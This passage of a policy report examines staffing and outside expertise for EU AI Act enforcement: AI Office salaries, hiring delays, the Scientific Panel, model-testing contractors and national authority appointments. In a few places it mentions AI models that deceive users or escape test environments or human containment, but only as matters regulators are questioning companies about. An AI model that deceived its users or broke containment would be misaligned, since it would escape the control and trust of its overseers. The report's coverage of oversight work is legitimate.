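| FG III | 15 years or more | 10 | €4,449 | €53,400 |
| FG IV | Under 5 years | 13 | €4,449 | €53,400 |
| FG IV | 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034 | €60,400 |
| FG IV | 17 years or more | 16 | €6,445 | €77,300 |

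These rates took effect on 1 July 2025. Union Syndicale, a union of EU staff, predicted in *US Flash July 2026* (2026) that pay would rise by more than 3% at the end of 2026, backdated to July. The engineer would be in grade 14, so the rise would give her at least €150 more a month. Staff pension contributions also rose in July, from 13.1% to 14.1% of basic salary, which would offset about €50 of that gain.

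Allowances substantially raise the pay of staff who move to Brussels with a family. Staff recruited from abroad generally receive an expatriation allowance of at least €715 a month. Those with a spouse or children can also receive a household allowance of €241 plus 2% of basic salary, according to *Remuneration* (2025), a pay sheet from Fusion for Energy, the EU's fusion energy body. Each dependent child adds €527, and an education allowance can add up to €358 per child for school costs. If the engineer is married with one child, she would receive at least €6,600 a month before deductions, even without the education allowance, compared with €5,034 for a single Belgian in the same job.

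Neither would pay national income tax on that salary. They would pay a separate EU tax and several other deductions instead, as euemployment.eu explains.

This pay is high by the standards of most member states. The average full-time salary in the EU was €41,500 in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU wages rise 4.3%, but sharp pay gaps persist across borders* (2026). A graduate with little experience starts at the Commission on 29% more than that, which is more than three times the Bulgarian average of €16,200. But the engineer's €60,400 before allowances is below the average salary across all occupations in two richer countries, Ireland (€64,400) and Denmark (€73,500).

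Hiring people as contract agents also keeps pay down. A permanent official or temporary agent in grade AD5, the usual starting grade for graduates, earns at least €6,153 a month, 38% more than a contract agent at the bottom of FG IV. The Commission could therefore hire technical recruits as temporary agents and pay them more without changing its pay scales, but it would need a larger staff budget.

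### Pay at the UK institute and at AI companies

The AI Security Institute competes for many of the same people. Its advert *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, offered £65,000 to £145,000 a year to researchers and engineers who try to break the safeguards of AI models. The euro amounts below use a rate of about €1.14 to the pound, based on currency conversions in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an autumn 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

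| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | Total in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | €74,000–€86,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | €97,000–€108,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | €120,000–€131,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | €143,000–€154,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | €165,000 |

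The lowest British offer is close to the €77,300 the Commission pays a contract agent with at least 17 years' experience. British staff pay UK income tax on the whole sum, and the Commission's allowances can add thousands of euros a year for an expatriate parent. The difference in take-home pay is therefore smaller than the difference in the table, but it is still large for a single mid-career researcher.

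Almost all of the British pay advantage comes from the technical allowance, which the government pays for scarce skills on top of modest base salaries. Without it, a level 3 recruit would earn about €45,000, less than a beginner in FG IV. If the Commission paid 20 technology specialists an allowance of €40,000 each, it would spend €800,000 a year, about a tenth of what it planned to spend on the Office's new supervisory work in 2027. The Commission could afford this, but the EU's staff rules would have to allow it.

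No public employer can match what the leading AI companies pay. Transformer reported that their technical staff can easily earn packages worth at least $1 million, and in some cases hundreds of millions. At the exchange rate in that article, $1 million is about €845,000, or 14 times the engineer's basic salary. Paying that much to 38 people would cost €32 million a year. The company figures are a year older than the British ones, but there is little reason to think pay has fallen since. The Office has to recruit people who care more about something other than pay, such as the chance to influence how the law applies to the most capable models.

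### Why hiring has been slow

Most of the public evidence about the Office's hiring problems comes from Transformer's interviews in autumn 2025. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but were not competitive for AI expertise. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales, which leave managers little room to make a better offer to a candidate from industry.

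Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. He is not a neutral source, because his organisation campaigns for strict enforcement of the AI Act and, as the article disclosed, funds Transformer's publisher. But the Commission's own timetable supports his account. The Commission asked people to apply by September 2026 for jobs that could not begin before 2027 and might never exist, and a good security engineer is likely to get other offers in that time.

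Siddhi Pal, who studies AI at the think tank Interface, said very few Europeans have the necessary skills. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay or would rather work in European centres of AI research such as London, Paris or Amsterdam than in Brussels. The 2026 jobs are all in Brussels. The British institute is based in London but lets staff work from several other cities and occasionally from abroad.

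Transformer reported that the Office is also under pressure to balance all 27 EU nationalities. Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires this and thought it more likely that politicians want a range of perspectives among the staff. An informal preference does little harm when hundreds of qualified people apply, but when only three or four candidates know how to investigate the theft of a model's weights, the Office may pass over the best of them because of nationality.

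The Commission has said that EU rules allow it to employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*), so Transformer slightly overstated the rule when it wrote that all Commission staff must be EU citizens. In 2023 the Commission chose the American economist Fiona Scott Morton as chief competition economist, but she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Officials who remember that episode may hesitate to propose an American for a job supervising American AI companies. The British institute, by contrast, can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas.

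Transformer found from public LinkedIn posts that at least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute during 2025. That was a small loss for an office with more than 125 staff at the time. If both came from the safety unit, their absence would have affected its work, and each replacement would have taken months to hire. No public count of later departures seems to exist.

Hiring also seems slow overall. The Office told Transformer that it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of 2025, but by late July 2026 it had only about 20 more staff than when the article was published. Departures may explain part of the shortfall.

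### The two senior posts that stayed empty

When the Commission presented the AI Office in May 2024, it had chosen a director and the heads of four units. The posts of lead scientific adviser and head of the AI safety unit were still open, and the Commission did not expect to announce either appointment before the summer, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). The Commission filled one post in December 2025 and the other in the summer of 2026.

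The AI Office's safety unit went about 18 months without a permanent head. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 19 December 2025 that Delescluse had the job, which had been vacant since the Office was set up. In June 2024, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) had passed on a report that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, would take the post, but he was never appointed. During the vacancy, the Office completed the Code of Practice, and companies became legally obliged to report serious incidents with their most capable models.

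The Commission first looked among its own staff for a lead scientific adviser on AI, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, objected in 2024 in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They argued that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a leading AI scientist already, and that without one the Office would struggle to attract other specialists. They pointed out that in under three months the British institute had hired people with a combined 50 years' experience at leading AI companies.

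In October 2024, the Commission opened the job of lead scientific adviser at the AI Office to outside candidates because it had found nobody suitable inside the EU institutions, according to Bertuzzi's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* (2024). Internal politics had also delayed the process. Candidates could apply from 15 November to 13 December (European Commission, *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Kroet reported in May 2025 that dozens had applied but the Commission still had not chosen anyone. The Commission had said that it would prefer a European.

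Low pay does not explain this delay very well. The Commission advertised the post at grade AD13, with basic pay of €16,500 to €18,700 a month at July 2025 rates, or at least €198,000 a year. That is well above the British institute's highest advertised salary. A leading scientist could have earned far more at an AI company, but dozens of people applied. The failed internal search added about four months, and choosing among outside applicants took more than a year.

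The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named Alessandro Abate as the adviser on 3 August 2026, the day after the Office's enforcement powers took effect and almost 20 months after applications closed. Abate is an Oxford professor who studies the verification and control of stochastic systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Researchers in this field look for mathematical guarantees that a system whose behaviour involves chance, such as a self-driving car, will stay within safe limits. That background should help him judge a company's claim that a fault cannot recur. He will need the safety unit's staff for the practical work of attacking and testing language models, which is further from his field.

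Delescluse, who heads the safety unit, has spent two decades in digital policy, according to Bertuzzi, and so knows how the Commission works. The scientific authority that Petropoulos and Reddel wanted therefore has to come mainly from Abate and the unit's specialists.

Kilian Gross, the first head of the regulation and compliance unit, has since left that post. His team drafted the original proposal for the AI Act, and he also served as the Office's deputy director. He now runs the directorate responsible for supercomputers, chips and quantum technology, according to EBRAINS's speaker biography *Kilian Gross*. His may be the "recent departure" that Bertuzzi mentioned in December 2025. Gross still works in the same Commission department, so his former colleagues can ask him what the drafters meant.

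### The specialists who came anyway

The Office has nonetheless hired people a well-funded research institute would want. Transformer named three in the safety unit. Jan Brauner, the unit's first member, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Specialists therefore move both ways between London and Brussels. The Commission also recruited 27 technology specialists for the Office in two rounds in 2024.

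The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported in August 2026 that about 170,000 people had applied for 1,500 entry-level posts in the EU institutions earlier that year. Few of them could analyse how a language model works, but with so many applicants for EU jobs, the Office should have little trouble finding paralegals, operations staff and junior lawyers. If the Commission leaves some of the 2027 posts unfilled, they will probably be those for technology specialists.

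Competition from London may also have eased for now. In November 2026, the British institute's careers page listed no open research posts. It also described Geoffrey Irving as the institute's former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, so the institute has not kept all its senior scientists either, despite its higher pay.

The AI Office may come to find it harder to keep specialists than to recruit them. If the 27 who joined after the 2024 hiring rounds are on the same terms as the 2026 contract agents, the first of them will reach the six-year limit in 2030, even if they want to stay.

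## The Scientific Panel and other outside experts

The AI Office can also draw on specialists who are unlikely to take a one-year contract in Brussels. The best known are the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Office and national authorities under Article 68 of the AI Act. The Office also pays contractors to test models, and it can ask for help from the Commission's scientists and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

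### How the Commission chose the panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the panel's detailed rules. The Commission appoints up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms after a public call. It must choose one to three nationals of each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as qualified people apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. Nationals of those 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

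During their term, panel members cannot work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. In its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the European Commission asked applicants to declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, large shareholdings, and the interests of their spouses, parents and children. The Commission can still appoint an expert who declares an interest, and then keep them out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes.

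These rules allow the Commission to appoint people who have left AI companies, such as Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. They also allow it to appoint people whose organisations test models for the companies, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI models before release. A stricter rule would make the panel look more independent but would exclude many of the people who know how the most capable models fail, because developers largely decide who can test a model before release.

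The Commission accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Bertuzzi (2025) had reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models from August 2025 to August 2026, before the Commission's full powers began. The wait for appointments disrupted that plan, since the panel had no members for the first ten of those twelve months.

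### Who the 60 members are

According to the European Commission, most of the panel's members work at universities and the others in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The Commission gives no exact breakdown. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës, who has led the non-profit The Future Society, as vice-chair.

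Two research institutes account for six of the panel's 60 members. Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others belong to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two more members used to, according to the University of Cambridge. Three come from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. This concentration is probably hard to avoid in a small field, but it may make the panel's views less varied than its members' nationalities.

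Eleven members are citizens of countries outside the EU and the European Economic Area, one fewer than the rules allow. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada have two each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each. The eleven include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. None of them could have applied for the AI Office's 2026 contract posts unless they were also EU citizens.

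Applicants needed expertise in at least one of eight fields. Three of these match incidents that companies must report under the Code of Practice:

- cyberattacks carried out with the help of a model
- the security of a developer's own systems, including the theft of model weights
- emergent risks, such as a model that deceives its users or escapes from its test environment

The other five fields are model testing, risk assessment, technical safeguards, misuse, and the measurement of computing power. Technical safeguards include procedures for responding to incidents, and misuse ranges from biological weapons to discrimination. One member, the Belgian legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, has written about incident reporting.

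The Commission wanted experts on general-purpose models because the rules on those models applied first. A national authority investigating biased hiring software could find panel members who understand fairness testing, but one investigating a faulty lift would probably have to find experts outside the panel.

### Pay, working time and secrecy

The Commission pays members only for leading a task as rapporteur or contributing to one, and only if the AI Office requested the task. It also refunds travel costs. A member who spends two weeks preparing an alert on their own initiative therefore has no right to payment, which gives busy academics a reason to leave that work to somebody else.

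Neither the regulation nor the call sets a daily rate or a number of hours. The call asks members to attend meetings, comment on drafts and "dedicate the necessary effort" to their tasks. If each member gave one day a month, the panel would supply 720 days of work a year, about as much as three or four full-time employees. The real figure could be much higher or lower, but most members have demanding jobs elsewhere.

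Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the Commission's rules on classified information. They serve in a personal capacity and cannot delegate their responsibilities, so a professor who receives a company's log files cannot have a doctoral student analyse them.

### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the panel to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. An alert on the second ground can lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk, and its developer then has to report serious incidents.

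A panel member can begin preparing an alert without anyone's permission, for example after discovering that a small developer's new model gives effective help to people breaking into hospital networks. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, may appoint a rapporteur and contributors after consulting the chair.

She then needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The panel's rules of procedure can allow a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. This could help when members are slow to reply, but a single objection might send the alert back to an ordinary vote.

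Article 90, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the alert to give the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. It sends the alert through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it.

The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If the Office asks for more information, the alert is not complete until the panel supplies it, so the process can take much longer. The Office then decides whether to use its powers over models under Articles 91 to 93. It must inform the board of member state representatives before it acts, and the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

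The Office can also close the alert without acting. The implementing regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company documents or a national authority's request for help, but not when it closes an alert. The 31 or more experts who voted for the alert might therefore never learn why the Office disagreed.

The panel does not appear to have issued any alert by early December 2026. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions none. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting, does not mention any either. At that meeting, members were still discussing the scope of their first work. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for secrets, but does not explicitly require it to publish alerts, so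 a confidential alert is possible, though unlikely.

The panel may have had concerns about the AI agent incidents of 2026 despite the absence of an alert. An alert is mainly meant to get the Office to use its powers, and by November the Office was already using them to question OpenAI and Anthropic. An alert would be more useful about a model or developer that the Office had overlooked.

### How the panel gets information from a company

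The panel cannot directly demand documents from a company. The rapporteur for a task can ask the AI Office to seek them if at least a third of the panel's members (20 people) authorise the request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The Office has two weeks to process a complete request. If it agrees, it may prepare a formal demand for the Commission to send.

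Only the rapporteur and contributors can see the company's reply, and only for a limited time. They must first explain how they will keep it safe, and the Office can refuse access if it sees a security risk. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but if an alert relied on documents that only three members had read, the other 57 would have to trust their colleagues' account of the evidence when voting.

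So far, the panel has contributed by supplying questions for the Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping human control. The European Commission reported that the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response.

Outside experts are well suited to writing questions for companies. Someone who has spent years studying how AI agents get around restrictions knows which details a company might leave out and can suggest a precise question in an hour. The Commission does not appear to have announced whether panel members will see the answers.

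### How a national authority can borrow an expert

National market surveillance authorities can ask for the panel's help in their own investigations. An authority sends the AI Office a request explaining what it wants the experts to do and why it needs them. The Office weighs the request against the panel's capacity and the needs of other countries. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

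The Office has two weeks to process a complete request, but an authority has only seven days to act on a serious incident report. In the invented Portuguese hiring case, the authority in Lisbon would therefore have to decide on its first measure before knowing whether it would get help. The panel could be much more useful afterwards, during the full evaluation of the system, which has no fixed deadline.

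The authority may also have to pay the experts. Article 69 of the AI Act allows fees for their advice and support, but the implementing regulation sets no rate. Its article on pay covers only tasks that the AI Office requested, so it is unclear who would pay an expert who worked for the Portuguese authority. A small authority that cannot estimate the cost in advance may choose not to ask for their help.

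No authority appears to have called on an expert yet. Authorities have had little reason to, because compulsory reports about high-risk systems are unlikely to arrive before December 2027. The current members' terms end in mid-2028, so unless the Commission renews their appointments, they would be available for only about the first six months of compulsory reporting.

### What the panel adds to the Office's own staff

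The panel gives the AI Office access to people it could not hire. A leading professor will not move to Brussels for the basic salary of about €60,000 that the Office offers a mid-career specialist, but may agree to spend a few days reviewing a technical analysis. The Office can also consult non-European citizens, researchers who would never leave their laboratories, and experts in fields too narrow to justify a full-time post. If a company reported that its model had helped someone design a pathogen, the Office might need an expert in that subject for one week and then not again for years.

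The panel sees incident reports only if the Office shares them. Its members cannot open an investigation, order a company to do anything or impose a fine, and the Office is free to ignore their advice. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint individual members to test a model on its behalf, which is the closest they can come to investigating an incident themselves.

An adviser who lives in Montreal and has classes to teach also cannot reliably do the urgent work of the first days after an incident. The panel first met in person almost six months after the Commission appointed it, although the Office can convene it at other times, as it did in October.

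Outside advice also takes up the staff's time. An employee of the Office has to choose suitable experts, check them for conflicts of interest, give them secure access to the evidence and turn their answers into a decision that a court would uphold. When the safety unit's 38 people do this work, they have less time to read reports and test models.

The panel will therefore help most in the later stages of an inquiry into a model. A company may send its root cause analysis weeks after its first report, and by then the Office can put precise questions to the right experts. Their advice could keep the Office from accepting a plausible but wrong explanation, but it cannot make up for a shortage of staff to read reports when they arrive.

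In November 2026, the Commission's list of panel members still included Alessandro Abate, the Office's lead scientific adviser, an overlap that is hard to explain. The independence rules concern ties to AI companies and do not expressly exclude Commission staff. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, members may not take instructions from anyone, which is difficult to reconcile with an ordinary job at the Commission.

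### Contractors who test models

Contractors can do practical work that the panel's members rarely have time for. In 2025, the Commission offered contracts worth €9 million for technical help with systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, and companies had until 25 August to bid, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

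The Commission divided the work into six lots. The table shows the contractors that have announced their role.

| Lot | Subject | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | None found |
| 3 | Loss of control | None found |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; leader not found |
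| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | None found |

The gaps matter for incident work because lots 2 and 3 cover cyberattacks and loss of control, and lot 6 would supply the tools for testing AI agents. The Commission may well have signed these contracts without the winners announcing it. The two groups whose roles are clear should both have started work. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year project, and Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) describes one running from January 2026 to the end of 2028.

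The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lists similar tasks for the first five lots. The contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes unacceptable. They build tests that only the Commission can use, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. They also brief the Office regularly on new developments, including incidents.

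Testing on demand is the most useful service after an incident. The Office can ask for red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, or for an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. If a developer claimed that its model had given a would-be poisoner no more help than a search engine would, an uplift study could check that claim. The study would take weeks or months because the researchers have to recruit participants and run the experiment safely.

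If all six contracts last three years, the Office is spending about €3 million a year on them. That would pay for about 30 external staff at the average cost in the Commission's Omnibus proposal. The contractors bring tools and experience that new recruits would need time to acquire. SecureBio (2026), for instance, had already won a contract to develop biological tests for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But a contractor's staff cannot demand documents or sign an order, and the Office may lose their knowledge when the contract ends.

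The pool of suitable people is so small that the same organisations appear in several roles. Adam Gleave, a member of the Scientific Panel, co-founded FAR.AI, and Markus Anderljung, another member, has worked for GovAI, a subcontractor in the same group. SaferAI, whose Chloé Touzet publicly advised the Office to concentrate on a few large developers, is also one of the Office's contractors. None of this is improper in itself, but the Office may get much the same opinion from its advisers, contractors and outside critics, and should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

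### The Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house scientific service, already works with the AI Office on research and as joint secretariat of the panel. Between September 2024 and June 2025, it coordinated a worldwide pool of experts who worked out how to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk (Joint Research Centre, 2025). After an incident, that work could determine whether a developer had to report it.

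According to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026), JRC and AI Office staff also wrote a paper on how much testing regulators can reasonably demand, published in *Science* in February 2026. This shows that the Office has colleagues at the JRC who can discuss test methods at a high level, but it is weaker evidence that they could help with an urgent investigation.

The JRC's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency has more relevant practical experience. The Commission opened it in 2023 to analyse the algorithms of very large online platforms for cases under the Digital Services Act. Its staff could therefore help the AI Office if, for example, a platform's AI system harmed users and the operator could not explain how. However, no public document appears to give the centre a formal role in incident inquiries under the AI Act, and its staff would still have their existing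 platform cases to handle.

### ENISA and the testing capacity planned for 2027

ENISA could help reconstruct an attack that involved an AI model and compare it with attacks elsewhere in Europe. It has a permanent role in the Advisory Forum, a separate body in which companies, academics and civil society groups advise the Commission (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Forum discusses general questions and does not investigate incidents. At the Forum's meeting on 16 November 2026, the AI Office presented an overview of technical developments, including incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

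In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission asked ENISA and the JRC to build a secure testing platform by the end of 2026. It would include cyber ranges, which are simulated copies of real networks where people can test attacks and defences without damaging anything. Investigators could use these simulations to see how an AI agent had moved through a company's systems.

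The Commission, however, intends the platform for public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, who would use it to find out how well AI can defend their networks, with their own access to the models and at their own expense. The plan expressly distinguishes this from testing whether models comply with the AI Act. The Commission does not appear to have announced the platform's opening by early December.

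The same plan provides for an EU evaluation capacity for AI models, which would be closer to what the Office needs. The Commission noted that most leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU, and wanted a European alternative. The new body would assess systemic risks, including cybersecurity, and the European Commission (2026) expects it to start work in 2027. It could test a model for the Office during an incident inquiry if the Office can obtain access to the model for it.

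The Commission also expects the new body to help developers comply with the Code of Practice. If the body tests a developer's safeguards before release, it might later have to help the Office find out why they failed, even though its own mistakes could be among the causes. The Office could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing a different tester after an incident, if Europe has more than one.

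Developers already hire outside testers under the Code, and must send the AI Office any reports they have from these testers. The reports can be valuable after an incident because they record what an outsider found before anyone had a reason to defend the model. Their value depends on the testers' qualifications and independence. The AI Office has held a workshop on these requirements, covered in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and the Commission plans to propose formal criteria.

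### Testing laboratories for national authorities

Most of this help is for the AI Office's work on general-purpose models. Article 84 of the AI Act is more useful to national authorities because it requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which would test AI systems and give independent technical advice at an authority's request.

An authority without its own laboratory could use an outside one to examine a failed system. In the Portuguese case, the laboratory could run the paired-CV test, so the authority would not need its own machine learning engineers for it. The authority would still have to secure the software and decide what the result meant in law.

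Article 84 sets no deadline for designating testing support structures, and the Commission does not appear to have designated any by early December 2026. It could give the task to the evaluation capacity planned for 2027, but that body will focus mainly on the systemic risks of general-purpose models. Testing a credit-scoring tool or the safety component of a lift requires different equipment and specialists. National authorities that want help with testing when the first compulsory reports arrive may have to arrange it themselves, through a university or private laboratory.

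## Which national authorities have been appointed and what resources the law requires

About ten of the EU's 27 countries have formally appointed the authorities that the AI Act requires, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. In most of the others, the government has named its preferred body or sent a bill to parliament. The Act also requires countries to give these authorities enough money and skilled staff, but it sets no figure for either. The Commission does not appear to have published the first national reports on these resources.

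### What Article 70 requires

Each country must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which receives incident reports, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page requires countries to give both kinds of authority adequate money, staff, technology and infrastructure.

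The authorities must have enough staff "permanently available" with an in-depth understanding of AI, data and computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. The staff must also know the relevant standards and laws. These requirements are demanding for most existing regulators. For example, a telecoms regulator already employs lawyers and network engineers but has had little reason to hire specialists in discrimination or product safety.

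An authority that relied on a university laboratory for all its AI expertise would struggle to meet the "permanently available" requirement, because the laboratory might be busy when a report arrived. But "available" does not clearly mean "employed", so a standing agreement to share engineers with another agency might be enough.

Article 70 sets no minimum number of staff, minimum budget or ratio to population. It requires resources to be adequate for the authority's tasks, and authorities will have almost no compulsory incident reports to handle until December 2027. A government can therefore plausibly defend a very small team today, but it must reassess its authorities' needs every year and would find the same team harder to defend in 2028. In Article 70, the Digital Omnibus changed only the paragraph on guidance for companies, not the rules on resources.

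### The reports on money and staff

Every member state had to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025 on its authorities' money and staff and say whether they were adequate. It must do so again every two years, so the next reports are due on 2 August 2027, four months before incident reporting becomes compulsory. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, a committee of member state representatives, which can discuss them and make recommendations.

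On 25 June 2025, Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission department that includes the AI Office, wrote to all 27 governments to remind them of the first deadline (European Commission, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). In an annex, he asked detailed questions about which authorities each country had chosen and under what law. He covered resources in one sentence, asking for a report on them and an assessment of whether they were adequate. His only specific question about staff skills concerned notifying authorities. A government could have answered every question without disclosing how many people at its market surveillance authority could examine a failed AI system.

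A month later, *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready for AI* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had given governments a detailed template for judging whether their authorities were adequate. The template may have been the annex or a separate document.

The Commission does not appear to have said how many countries reported, and Article 70 does not require it to publish the reports. Those submitted on time probably contained little about existing staff, since most countries had not yet appointed their authorities and could only describe plans.

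### What the Commission can do about a country that falls short

The Board's recommendations are not binding, and the Board is made up of the governments whose staffing it would judge. The Commission's stronger option is an infringement procedure. It formally warns a government and can then take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. On its page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the Commission warns that it may start this procedure against any country that missed the deadline for appointing an authority.

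As of early December 2026, 16 months after the deadline, the Commission does not appear to have acted against the governments that missed it. One likely reason is that in the autumn of 2025 it would have had to act against about 20 governments, just as it was preparing to ask them to agree to the Digital Omnibus.

The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules, partly because national authorities were late. Countries that missed the deadline gained 16 months before their authorities had to enforce the rules on hiring and credit software, which made their delay less urgent.

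The Commission would find it harder to prove in court that an authority is understaffed than that a country has not appointed one. It would have to show that the authority's resources were not "adequate", and much of its evidence would come from the country's own report, which the government has an incentive to make favourable. The case would be easier if the authority had visibly failed, for example by repeatedly missing the seven-day limit for acting on incident reports. Until then, Article 70 may be most useful to the authorities' directors, who can cite it when they ask their finance ministries for more staff.

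### The record of appointments

One week before the August 2025 deadline, 13 countries had not publicly announced their authorities and 21 had not proposed a law giving those authorities their powers, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of official websites and press reports. The study gives three explanations for the delays. Regulators and ministries disagreed over who should get which powers, as reportedly happened in France. Some parliaments were slow, as in Luxembourg, where a bill had been waiting for months. Political events also caused delays, notably in Germany, which held an early election.

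ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* reported that only seven countries had appointed a regulator by September 2025. A Portuguese ministry official told the newspaper that the AI Board had moved its September meeting to late October because most countries were behind. The Commission advised countries without an authority to send provisional representatives to the Board's working groups so they could at least take part in discussions.

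Most later counts rely on the Commission's list of single points of contact, the market surveillance authorities that deal with the Commission, other countries and the public on their countries' behalf. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found eight of the 27 member states on the list in March 2026. The list still had eight entries in April, but the Commission marked those for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting a final national decision, so only five appointments were final.

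The list also omitted countries that had already appointed authorities. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had appointed both kinds of authority.

| Position in June 2026 | Member states | On the Commission's list in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority appointed (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia | Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Slovenia (pending) |
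| Bill, announcement or one appointment (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden | Latvia, Luxembourg (pending), Spain (pending) |
| No authority appointed (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece | None |

Slovenia's law took effect in November 2025, but five months later the Commission's list still showed its appointment as pending. Finland's law took effect in January 2026, but Finland was not on the list. The list is therefore a poor guide to which countries have appointed an authority, though it shows which authorities a company or foreign regulator could find through the Commission.

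Germany has since joined the first group. Its law took effect on 29 July 2026 and put the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, in charge of most AI supervision, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, the country's association of testing companies, welcomed the choice of a single main authority but called for the government to build up capable authorities quickly. Poland may also have moved up, since the lower house of its parliament passed a bill on 11 June.

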